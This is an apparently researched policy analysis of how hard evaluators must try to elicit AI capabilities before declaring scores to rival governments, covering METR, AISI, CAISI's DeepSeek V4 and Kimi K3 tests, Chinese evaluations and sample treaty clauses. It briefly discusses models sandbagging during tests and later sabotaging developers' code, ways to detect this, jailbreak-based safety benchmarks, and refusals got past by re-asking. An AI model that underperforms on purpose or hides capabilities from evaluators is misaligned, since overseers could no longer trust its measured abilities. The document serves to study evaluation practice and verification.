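Some of the rules in METR's companion protocol leave less to judgement. METR wanted an evaluation that a developer could specify in advance, an outsider could audit, and a small team could complete in about a month for a few million dollars. The protocol's basic test of elicitation is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve model performance". It also gives numerical rules for the token budget and repeated runs.

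METR's rule is that the token budget for a task should be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it, which is far more than current practice. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, would take an expert about 20 hours. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the rule would set a budget of at least $4,000 per attempt, 50 times the roughly $80 that AISI's most expensive attempts cost. Two governments could apply the rule and get the same minimum budget if they agreed on the wage, the hours and the price of tokens, although prices have the problems described earlier.

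METR's rule for repeat runs puts the burden of proof on whoever says a model is weak. Suppose a developer must be 95% confident that a model is below some danger threshold. If the confidence interval still includes the threshold after one run of each task, the testers either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. They must also correct for early stopping, because someone who checks after every round and stops at the first favourable result will get one by luck more often than the 95% figure implies.

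Such a rule tells testers when to stop repeating a test, not when to stop improving it. More runs give a more precise estimate of what the model does with one scaffold and one set of prompts, but they can't show that a better scaffold exists.

Testers may lose access to a model before they are satisfied. METR had about ten days to work on the spurious failures of OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, which was apparently not enough. A small amount of work on the scaffold had brought substantial gains, and many remaining failures still looked fixable. METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. That conclusion was right under METR's own guidelines, but a treaty with a filing deadline would need a way to record it.

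### What METR does now

METR's best-known measure is now the time horizon, and the main difficulty is finding tasks that the models fail. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the strongest models solve almost all of it. A stopping rule based on sorting failures is of little use when models fail so few tasks. The resulting score is a lower bound because the tasks were too easy, however thorough the elicitation was.

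Saturation also makes small gains from elicitation hard to detect. A January note by METR (2026) put the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the latest models. Its author had "no idea" whether Claude's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If a better scaffold raised a horizon by a similar amount, testers might not be able to detect the gain, and could stop well before they ran out of useful improvements.

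METR still distinguishes easily fixed faults from real limits. When it compared commercial coding agents with its own scaffolds, it looked for technical faults in runs where the commercial product had done much worse, and re-scored correct answers that the software had rejected because of spacing. The "top five" rule is harder to find in this recent work, so it is better to treat the rule as a proposal than as METR's current method.

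### Rules that require effort and rules that require disclosure

The European Union comes closest to making elicitation effort a legal duty. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They can also show this in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gave August 2, 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement.

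The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the commitment on elicitation. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what likely misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Such methods include extra inference compute, better scaffolds and tools, and fine-tuning. The commitment requires effort as well as disclosure.

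A duty to use the state of the art has the advantage of becoming stricter as methods improve, without anyone amending the text. But it assumes that people know what the state of the art is. That may be reasonable for companies that publish research and answer to one regulator. Two rival governments would each know their own secret methods but could only guess at the other's, so they might disagree about the standard before testing anything.

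AISI also requires effort, but only from its own researchers. Its checklist has them set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test data out of their development work. It also has them fix egregious failures and try to improve the prompts, which AISI describes as "exhausting prompt techniques that could improve model performance". The checklist has no test for when the techniques are exhausted, and AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still evolving.

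AISI requires its researchers to report negative results, which may be its most useful contribution to a stopping rule. It introduced the requirement to prevent duplicated effort, but a list of failed attempts also helps a reader judge whether the testers stopped too soon. If 30 changes to the scaffold have failed to raise a score, that score is better evidence of the model's limit than if only two have. However, AISI shares these results among its own teams, so a rival state would have no access to them.

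The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science took up part of this approach in July 2026. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, but not China. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to divide the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80% to tune their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. It also advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on results, including settings they later discarded.

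This division reduces overfitting but makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 100 tasks might have only 25 left for the final score. If a model solves half of them, the standard error is 10 percentage points, compared with 5 points for all 100 tasks. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more.

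The Network's guidance does not specify how much tuning is enough. Evaluators should elicit capabilities "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective", which need not be the model's maximum. The guidance is written for third-party evaluators who run simple automated tests, and it largely leaves tests of agents, where scaffolds and token budgets matter most, to other documents.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) includes a more practical approach to stopping from France's AI evaluation institute. The institute advises evaluators to ask first which decision their work will inform and what result would change it, then to start with light testing and go further only if there is reason to. This saves money when the tester and the decision-maker are on the same side. With declared scores, however, the decision-maker is a foreign government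 that has good reason not to reveal what score would alarm it.

American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of "preliminary best practices" in January 2026 and asked for comments until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's principles for designing a test as comparability, external validity (how well results carry over to real use), cost control and performance optimisation (NIST's term for elicitation).

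These principles conflict, because improving performance costs money and tuning each model separately can make comparisons less direct. Each evaluator decides how to balance them, so two evaluators could follow the draft and stop at different points. The draft encourages disclosure by having evaluators document their settings and by listing the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want transcripts to be a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents.

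Leading AI developers have described their practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The report lists "proper elicitation of model capabilities" and consistent test procedures among the things that make an assessment valid. It also recommends distinguishing refusals from limits on what the model can do. But the Forum presents this as a snapshot of current practice and does not require elicitation effort or disclosure.

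The Forum's sequence of assessments contains a kind of stopping rule. A developer can first compare a new model with an older one that it already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer may need no further assessment. Otherwise, the developer tests for specific dangerous skills and may then simulate much of an attack. This saves effort on weak models, but it also allows testing to end because of a low score that poor elicitation may have produced.

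*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, addresses "the quality of *reporting*, not the quality of the underlying evaluations". A developer must name the versions of the model it tested, say which safeguards were active, and describe its elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail". If it did not test the version it released, full credit also requires an estimate of how the capabilities of the tested and released versions differ. A developer that put almost no effort into elicitation could still earn full credit by describing that effort clearly.

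STREAM's approach to secrecy is more relevant to governments. When publishing a detail could help an attacker, the developer can withhold it from the public report, show it to an independent third party such as a safety institute, and publish that party's statement. McCaslin and colleagues also cite Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests as a reason to want more transparency. The example also shows the weakness of any reporting rule, since a company willing to rig a test can be just as willing to falsify the report.

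### Whose effort the score should match

Under all of these rules, how much effort is enough depends on who is expected to use the model. An ordinary user has the public version with its safeguards on, and probably won't build a scaffold. Human uplift studies measure what such people can achieve by comparing their performance on a task when they use a model and when they use ordinary tools such as internet search. The participants do the elicitation themselves, so the level of effort depends on their skill and patience. Draft guidance on evaluating uplift is open for comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

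Redwood Research uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for work that puts an upper limit on what people could get a model to do. Testers stand in for attackers, and the limit holds only if the testers are at least as capable. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, whom the contractors probably outnumber and likely exceed in skill. This suggests that testers can reasonably stop once a team clearly better than the attackers has made a serious attempt.

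The rule fails when the attacker is a large state. No ordinary evaluator could claim to outclass a major intelligence service, and a state's testers could do so only with access to comparable people, computing power and secret methods. The rule also fails over time, because attackers learn new methods. Redwood suggests repeating the tests as methods improve, which can work while the developer controls the model. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, even if a later test shows that it is more dangerous than anyone thought.

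The most relevant elicitation effort for a declared score is usually the declaring state's own, and its military and intelligence services may have the developer's help. In 2024 METR expected developers to have "significantly better agents" than the simple ones it provided. It later found no significant advantage for two commercial agents on long tasks, but those were public products, and developers' private scaffolds may be better.

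METR gave another reason for active elicitation, which applies directly to rival states. An outside evaluator may worry that a developer has altered a model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping most of the relevant abilities. Prompting or fine-tuning the model makes this deception less likely to succeed. A state testing a rival's model should therefore try harder to elicit its abilities than it expects any ordinary user to.

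All these users are trying to get something out of the model. Redwood Research separates this from "generalization-bounding elicitation", which estimates the limit of what the model itself might do when a situation in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour. For example, a model might underperform during testing and then, unprompted, use its full ability to sabotage its developer's code. Adding testers does not settle this question, because the uncertainty is about how the model's behaviour will change outside the test.

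Testers who want to stop here need evidence that the model is not sandbagging, or that their training would have removed the behaviour. Redwood suggests checking whether the model can think of ways to sandbag, whether its scores depart from the trend set by earlier models, and whether it fails easy tasks while passing harder ones. Sandbagging on only a few tasks tends to produce suspicious results, while sandbagging on many risks being removed by ordinary training. The argument is weaker for unfamiliar abilities, since nobody knows what a normal score would be. The Redwood post's author doubted at the time that models could sandbag selectively, but that judgement concerned much weaker models than today's.

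A state should specify which of the two limits its declaration is meant to support. A score from a team of expert attackers can be convincing evidence about misuse but provide little evidence about loss of control, the subject on which Sheehan proposed technical exchanges between the United States and China.

### Which rules rivals could apply alike

Two governments that distrust each other could use some of these rules now, at least for models that both can run. Other rules depend on one tester's honesty or judgement.

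| Rule | From | Would both sides get the same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget twice the cost of human labour | METR | Yes, with agreed wages, task lengths and token prices |
| Repeat until the confidence interval is below the threshold | METR | Yes, with the same tasks, settings and formula, apart from chance |
| Keep tuning and final tasks separate | The Network | Yes, if testers cannot see the final tasks in advance |
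| Fix every spurious failure | METR | Often, if both read the same transcripts and agree on how to repair them |
| Address the top five causes of failure | METR | No, because testers choose how to group the causes |
| Use state-of-the-art methods | European Commission | No, if each side keeps its best methods secret |
| Exhaust the prompt techniques | AISI | No, because nothing marks the point of exhaustion |
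| Describe the version, safeguards and techniques | McCaslin and colleagues | They could fill in the same form, but not confirm that the other's answers are true |

The rules that rivals could apply in the same way mostly concern quantities, such as money, repeats and the division of tasks. They make scores more comparable, but a tester can follow all of them and still use a poor scaffold. The rules that bring a score closer to the best the model can do depend much more on good faith.

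METR's final declaration shows this problem most clearly, because it is about what the testers know. A rival could prove it wrong by finding an easy improvement, but could not establish that the testers had been unaware of one. The testers might be telling the truth while another agency of their government has a much better scaffold it has never shown them. Between states, the declaration would have to cover what the whole government knows, and an official who signed it would need access to work that intelligence agencies rarely share.

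## What happened when governments scored foreign models

No government has declared a capability score to a rival, but government institutes and state-backed laboratories have tested foreign models and published the results. The models' developers usually have their own scores, so each case resembles a declaration that the other side has checked.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that V4 was about 8 months behind the best American models and roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI read DeepSeek's own figures as placing V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about 2 months old.

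CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, including maximum reasoning. To rule out a faulty installation, it reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On the agent tests, every model ran in Inspect's ReAct scaffold. The budget was 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-Bench Verified and 1 million each on PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in a different language, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges.

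To turn scores into months, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance of success is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a task where V4 has a 50% chance, Opus should succeed about 75% of the time.

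### Choice of benchmarks or lack of effort

DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's could differ because the two used different benchmarks or because CAISI elicited less of the model's capability. CAISI's scores for V4 and Opus 4.6 help distinguish between these explanations.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 63% | 46% | −17 |
| PortBench (agent test) | 60% | 44% | −16 |
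| CTF-Archive-Diamond (agent test) | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (agent test) | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | +5 |

V4 is ahead on four of the nine benchmarks and far behind on three. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and V4 had only one benchmark each in cyber and abstract reasoning. The three benchmarks on which V4 did worst therefore carry half the weight, and the three mathematics contests carry a fifth. The formula also assigns each model a single ability for every kind of task, which poorly describes a model that leads in mathematics and trails badly in cyber. A different mix of benchmarks would have given V4 a different lag.

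The same three benchmarks drew the most detailed criticism of the evaluation. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out that CAISI had run V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest. PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot check it, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert also noted that an index from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks with a similar statistical method, has shown open models 3 to 7 months behind closed ones since early 2025.

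Their other objection is that CAISI put too little effort into eliciting the models' capabilities. It gave models a command line and a simple loop with a fixed token budget, whereas developers train models to work in products such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert want each model tested in its preferred scaffold with prompts written for it. They mention that AI had already helped to port Bun, a large software project, to another programming language, a kind of work that had looked impossible in simple test setups. The example suggests that simple scaffolds understate what models can do, but not that they understate Chinese models more than American ones. Brand, who wrote most of the critique, thinks the gap between the best open models and the closed ones is smaller than Lambert thinks it is.

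CAISI does not appear to have replied publicly, but its original report addresses some of these points. According to the report, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and held scaffolds and weighted token budgets constant to keep the scores comparable. Committing in advance rules out choosing benchmarks by their results, but it does not show that the mix was neutral. Holding scaffolds and budgets constant is a good way to compare models under equal conditions, but a weak way to measure how much V4 can do.

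PortBench is a harder case because it is private. DeepSeek cannot have trained V4 on the benchmark's tasks, so CAISI has more reason to trust the score, but DeepSeek has less because it cannot check the tasks or the marking.

CAISI's check on GPQA Diamond was also narrow, because the benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions. Matching DeepSeek's score showed that the model was running properly but did not test the scaffold or the token budget. CAISI suspects that these settings, along with the system prompt, lowered its scores on SWE-Bench Verified. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's agent results would have been a better check.

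Effort could plausibly explain part of V4's deficit on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, if ReAct suits V4 worse than it suits Opus. It is less likely to explain the largest deficit, on ARC-AGI-2, because CAISI lists no agent budget for that test. CAISI found a similar pattern in its December 2025 evaluation of an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics contest (93% against 92%) but much lower on the cyber benchmark Cybench (40% against 74%). A poorly fitting scaffold lowers scores most on agent tests, but a real difference in ability would probably show there too, so the pattern fits both explanations.

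### A second opinion from London

UK AISI tested V4 under other settings. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports its results on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. V4 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even at release.

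| Source | Tests | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's figures, as CAISI read them | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| Epoch AI's index, cited by Brand and Lambert | Many benchmarks, for open models generally | 3 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | The Last Ones | more than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |

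AISI also raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 short tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before. This is the best evidence that the token budget explains little of V4's lag, although matching each model to its nearest equivalent is a coarse test that would miss a small shift. A tight budget may have made V4's lag look smaller, because stronger models generally gain more from extra tokens. The type of task made a larger difference. One institute, testing one model, measured a lag of 5 months on short tasks and more than 7 on a long one. Most of the difference between the 2-month and 8-month estimates therefore probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. The effect of the scaffold is still unknown, because neither institute published results for V4 with a second scaffold.

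UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did no elicitation specific to them. V4 occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved taking apart compiled software, and the testers got past this by asking again. AISI also found that the gap in cyber had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. On that reading, two allied governments have published opposite trends, but both could be right because the British trend covers only cyber and the American one covers five fields.

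The same token budget also costs very different amounts with different models. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus. If V4 had even a small chance of success per attempt, that chance would matter more than its average progress.

DeepSeek may accept that V4 is behind. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the company concedes shortfalls in reasoning and agent work in its technical paper. The 2-month figure is thus CAISI's inference from DeepSeek's benchmark results, and DeepSeek might not defend it. McGuire argues that V4 shows American export controls are working. When people draw such conclusions from a lag of a few months, both governments have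 a motive to dispute how testers measured it.

### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its parameters by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes limited each attempt at The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber test, to 100 million tokens. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which until then had been the strongest open-weight model in cyber.

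K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had managed six and seven. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for K3's true completion rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. The second benchmark, ExploitBench, gives firmer evidence of a gap. It tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest models gained the ability to run any code they chose on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so on none.

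The institutes switched off the external safeguards on the American closed models to reduce refusals and measure the most those models could do. They left K3 as it was and reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Although the treatment was unequal, its effect was close to equal if K3 really did not refuse. The scores therefore compare what K3 can do for anyone with what the American models can do for a user with special access. An ordinary criminal would face the American safeguards, so the difference in what they could get from the two is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

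UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. Its overall cyber score therefore comes from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores draw on more tasks from more areas. The institutes gave K3 a wider margin of error to account for this, but that margin may not cover the possibility that K3 is unusually weak at writing exploits and better at other kinds of attack.

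The assessment states the token limit but does not name a scaffold or mention fine-tuning. Outsiders could not have fine-tuned K3 before Moonshot published its parameters. AISI planned to test the model again after that, on the same basis as other open models. A first score produced within a week, with whatever access the developer allows, is likely to be a lower bound, and a government that receives one should expect it to be revised.

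### How Chinese evaluators test American models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models in July 2025, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the lab ran its general agent tests in Inspect's ReAct scaffold, the same British software that CAISI later used on V4. Evaluators in China and the US have already used the same scaffold without any agreement to do so.

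The evaluators did not settle on a common budget. The laboratory capped each attempt at 75 messages and gave no token limit for these tests. An action in ReAct usually takes two messages, one from the model and one with the result, so the cap allows about 37 actions of any length. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, a model got credit if any of five attempts succeeded. For most question-and-answer benchmarks, the laboratory used the default settings of OpenCompass, a Chinese evaluation platform, and took existing scores from its leaderboard where it could.

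Some of the results look like failures of elicitation. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved 17% of a set of programming-contest problems, while the much smaller Qwen-3-8b solved 35%. The larger model did slightly better on another coding benchmark, so weak programming ability is unlikely to explain the gap. Qwen-3-32b also scored higher on GAIA with its step-by-step reasoning turned off (34%) than with it on (26%). A Chinese laboratory seems to have underestimated a Chinese model's capabilities, with no motive to do so. If an American evaluator produced a similar result, it would have trouble persuading Chinese officials that the error was accidental.

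For its cyber tests, the laboratory assumed an attacker with some knowledge of the field. It gave models a Linux system with security tools, unrestricted internet access and permission to install any software. It concluded that no model had crossed its "yellow line", an early-warning threshold, for cyber attacks. A conclusion about what models cannot do depends on how hard the testers tried. Internet access would tend to raise scores, since models can look up published solutions.

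The two countries differ more in access than in method. The Shanghai testers used every closed model through its developer's public service, so they had to test with safeguards in place and could not use versions trained to comply. American testers can download most leading Chinese models, and they can get American ones with safeguards disabled. Unless access changes, Chinese scores for American models will be lower bounds more often than American scores for Chinese models, even if both sides are equally skilled.

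The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas of risk and adds more complex cyber scenarios. The rules behind such tests are also changing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites a second version of the framework by the laboratory and Concordia AI, from July 2026, and a third version of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September.

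A second Chinese group, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, measured how often models gave harmful responses. *ForesightSafety Bench* tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, first with plain requests and then with five jailbreak methods. A refusal improves a model's result on this kind of test but worsens it on a capability test.

Elicitation effort changes these scores too. Meta's Llama models looked safe until the testers used jailbreaks, which raised the rate of successful attacks several-fold and in some cases by orders of magnitude. The Claude models' safety scores largely held under jailbreaks and occasionally improved. Tong and colleagues ranked the Claude models safest overall, with DeepSeek and GPT models close behind. This ranking is some evidence that the testers did not favour their own country's developers. Their overview does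 not name the jailbreak methods or give a token budget or scaffold, so a tester elsewhere could not repeat the tests from it.

### What allied institutes learned by testing together

Allied institutes have run joint exercises to see how much their results differ when they test the same model. In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B. Their scores on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, differed by more than 5 percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

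The testers met weekly, exchanged code and output records, and read the transcripts together. They found that they had used different software for extracting answers and different limits on how long the model could reason. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for the United Kingdom. Even in a simple test of one model by three friendly governments, the testers needed full access to each other's work to find the error.

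A second difference in the same exercise came from prompting. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American score was 82.7, the Singaporean 77.5 and the British 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time on detailed instructions, while the others had used basic ones. Debugging could not remove the gap, because each score was correct for the effort behind it. The institutes instead reported the range of scores across different prompts.

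*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third exercise, which included two cyber benchmarks. Testers from the UK, the EU and Australia first ran two open models with identical settings: 2.5 million tokens, ten attempts per task and a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). They then changed one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect. Two prompts that were more elaborate than the original slightly lowered scores, and the models solved almost no additional tasks when the token limit was doubled. Later AISI studies found large gains from higher token limits, probably because they tested much stronger models.

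One of the two models, Model E, ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, the harder benchmark. Raising the limit to 5 million tokens barely helped, because Model E mostly repeated itself. A state that reported how often its model hit the limit would therefore not show that a higher limit would have raised the score.

Temperature was the exception. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score on the easier benchmark by 39% but hardly changed Model F's, probably because only Model F's other settings discarded improbable words. Agreeing on a temperature would therefore do little to standardize two governments' tests unless they also agreed on those settings.

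The exercise also produced a reporting error of a kind that could cause trouble between rivals. Seah and colleagues' detailed results show that Model E got worse as temperature rose, but their list of key findings names Model F. UK AISI's summary of the project, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the mistake, so anyone who read only the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about both models.

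Faults in the test environment were common. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on the easier benchmark and 13% of Model E's. On one task both models failed all ten times, and the testers traced a failure to the test machine, which could not reach a file that opened normally in a web browser. On another, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Stronger models could probably have worked around many of these faults, so the faults could exaggerate the difference between two models.

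The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the group is now called, warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, for example because one has compressed its parameters to save memory. It advises evaluators to record the provider and to investigate if early results differ substantially from the developer's. CAISI's check on GPQA served this purpose. UK AISI reports that the network's members plan to agree on further practices, particularly for agents.

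The third exercise also tested how safely models handle fraud and private information in nine languages. Two AI judges disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually by being too lenient. The Canadian team found that one model resisted some attacks better in Farsi than in English, and suspected that it was worse at following the attackers' instructions in Farsi. A state that tested a foreign model only in the state's own language could mistake weak language skills for strong safeguards.

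## Rules that two rival states could write

Allied institutes could sort out differences after a test by reading each other's transcripts. Rival governments would probably not share transcripts, so they would have to settle more of the rule in advance. The rule could take at least five forms: a fixed protocol, a minimum effort, a signed declaration of best effort, a pair of scores, or a capability curve.

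Suppose two governments test their best models on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and tools, and change only the token budget.

| Tokens per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 34% | 40% |
| 10 million | 46% | 45% |
| 100 million | 58% | 50% |

Each tenfold increase in tokens adds 12 points to A's score and 5 to B's. If the scores rise steadily between these budgets, the models tie when $34+12x=40+5x$, where $x$ is the number of tenfold increases above 1 million tokens. That gives $x\approx0.86$, or about 7 million tokens, with B leading below that budget and A above it.

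The sample clauses below are illustrations, and no government has proposed them.

### A fixed protocol

> Each party shall run every agreed task five times in the agreed version of the scaffold, with 10 million tokens per attempt, and report the average success rate.

This clause tests both models under one set of conditions, and A scores 46 to B's 45. If the clause set a budget of 1 million tokens, B would lead by 6 points, and at 100 million A would lead by 8. Governments that had already tested their models would know this, and each would argue for the budget that produced the result it wanted. They could reduce the problem by agreeing on budgets before either side trains the models to be tested.

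The nearest existing rule comes from MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software that the industry group MLCommons runs. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, everyone in MLPerf's Closed division must use the same AI model as the reference version, which makes the comparison "apples-to-apples". The Open division allows a different model or retraining. Companies seem willing to accept the tighter rules, since AIwire (2025) reported that most activity in version 5.0 of the inference tests was in the closed datacenter category, where 23 organisations submitted nearly 18,000 results.

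But MLPerf compares machines running the same model, while governments would compare models using the same scaffold. The scaffold tests showed that a common scaffold can suit one model much better than another, so a protocol that is identical for both sides can still favor one of them.

A fixed protocol also lets developers tune their models to the test. For its tests of computer processors, SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, bans "benchmark specials", which are techniques tuned so narrowly to the tests that they would not reasonably be expected to help other programs. SPEC usually accepts a technique if the tester shows that it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%. It compares the median of ten runs with the technique to the median of ten without it.

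Two governments could adopt a similar rule, under which a prompt or training method counts only if it also raises scores on tasks that nobody used for tuning. This rule would be harder to apply, because SPEC requires the right to review the source code of the programs in such a demonstration, whereas a government is unlikely to let a rival search its best model's training data for copies of the test tasks.

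### A minimum with freedom to do more

> Each party shall allow at least 10 million tokens per attempt, and may use any larger budget.

A minimum standard for elicitation effort rules out the least informative scores. A's government can no longer report 34%, and whoever receives its declaration knows that the model can do at least as well as its score, unless luck or leaked answers raised it.

However, a minimum is worse than a fixed protocol for ranking models. A's government may report 46 from a test with 10 million tokens, while B's reports 50 from a test with 100 million. Both have complied, and B appears to be 4 points ahead, although A leads at each budget. If the governments make the opposite choices, A reports 58 and B reports 45, so A appears to lead by 13 points, when its lead is 1 point at 10 million tokens and 8 points at 100 million.

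A government can stop at the minimum to make its model seem weak or go beyond it to make the model seem strong, so the declared score depends partly on what the government wants its rival to believe. Requiring a score at exactly 10 million tokens, alongside any higher score, would remove most of this problem.

The clause also covers only the kinds of effort it lists. A government could use 10 million tokens per attempt and still run the model in a scaffold that doesn't keep it on task, so a serious minimum would need a requirement for each kind of effort, including scaffolds, repeated attempts and fine-tuning.

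### Best effort and a signature

> Each party shall report its best score. A senior official shall certify that the government knows of no method that would raise that score by more than 5 points using up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

This clause is meant to bring the certified score close to the model's ceiling. A's government could not certify a score below 53, because it knows that 100 million tokens would raise the score to 58. B's government could stop at 10 million tokens and certify 45, since the larger budget adds only 5 points. A's reported score would always be higher, by 3 to 13 points. Without the limit of 100 million tokens, A's government could never sign while more tokens kept adding 12 points at a time.

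The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the OPCW implements, already requires states to declare the maximum production capacity of each plant that made chemical weapons. Article II defines capacity as the amount of a chemical the plant could make in a year. The figure is the output "under conditions optimized for maximum quantity", as demonstrated in at least one test run. If no such figure is available, the state gives the output that engineers calculate from the plant's design. A state therefore cannot declare a low capacity just because it used to run the plant slowly.

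The treaty's verification annex, reproduced in OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, uses this production capacity figure to work out how much a state must destroy in each period. The treaty's negotiators therefore had to expect some states to understate their capacity, just as a government hiding a strong model would understate the model's score.

The comparison fails because engineers can estimate, without running a plant, the most its equipment can produce, but nobody can calculate a model's score from its design. A declared score therefore has no equivalent fallback. The convention also counts only the process a plant uses, or the planned one if the plant isn't operating yet. The equivalent for a model would be the government's current scaffold, but its programmers could replace that next month without changing the model, so a rival would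 also worry about a better scaffold.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a stricter declaration in *Declare and Justify*. AI developers would list the assumptions behind their safety tests, including that testers elicited enough of the model's capability, and justify each one to outside experts. If the experts found a justification inadequate, development should stop.

Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption about elicitation may be justifiable for misuse risks, provided that evaluators have much more access than the likely attackers. For example, evaluators might fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. For risks from what a model might do by itself, they currently see no clear way to justify a claim of full elicitation. Their argument about misuse also works poorly between states, because a government's testers have no more access than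 its own military.

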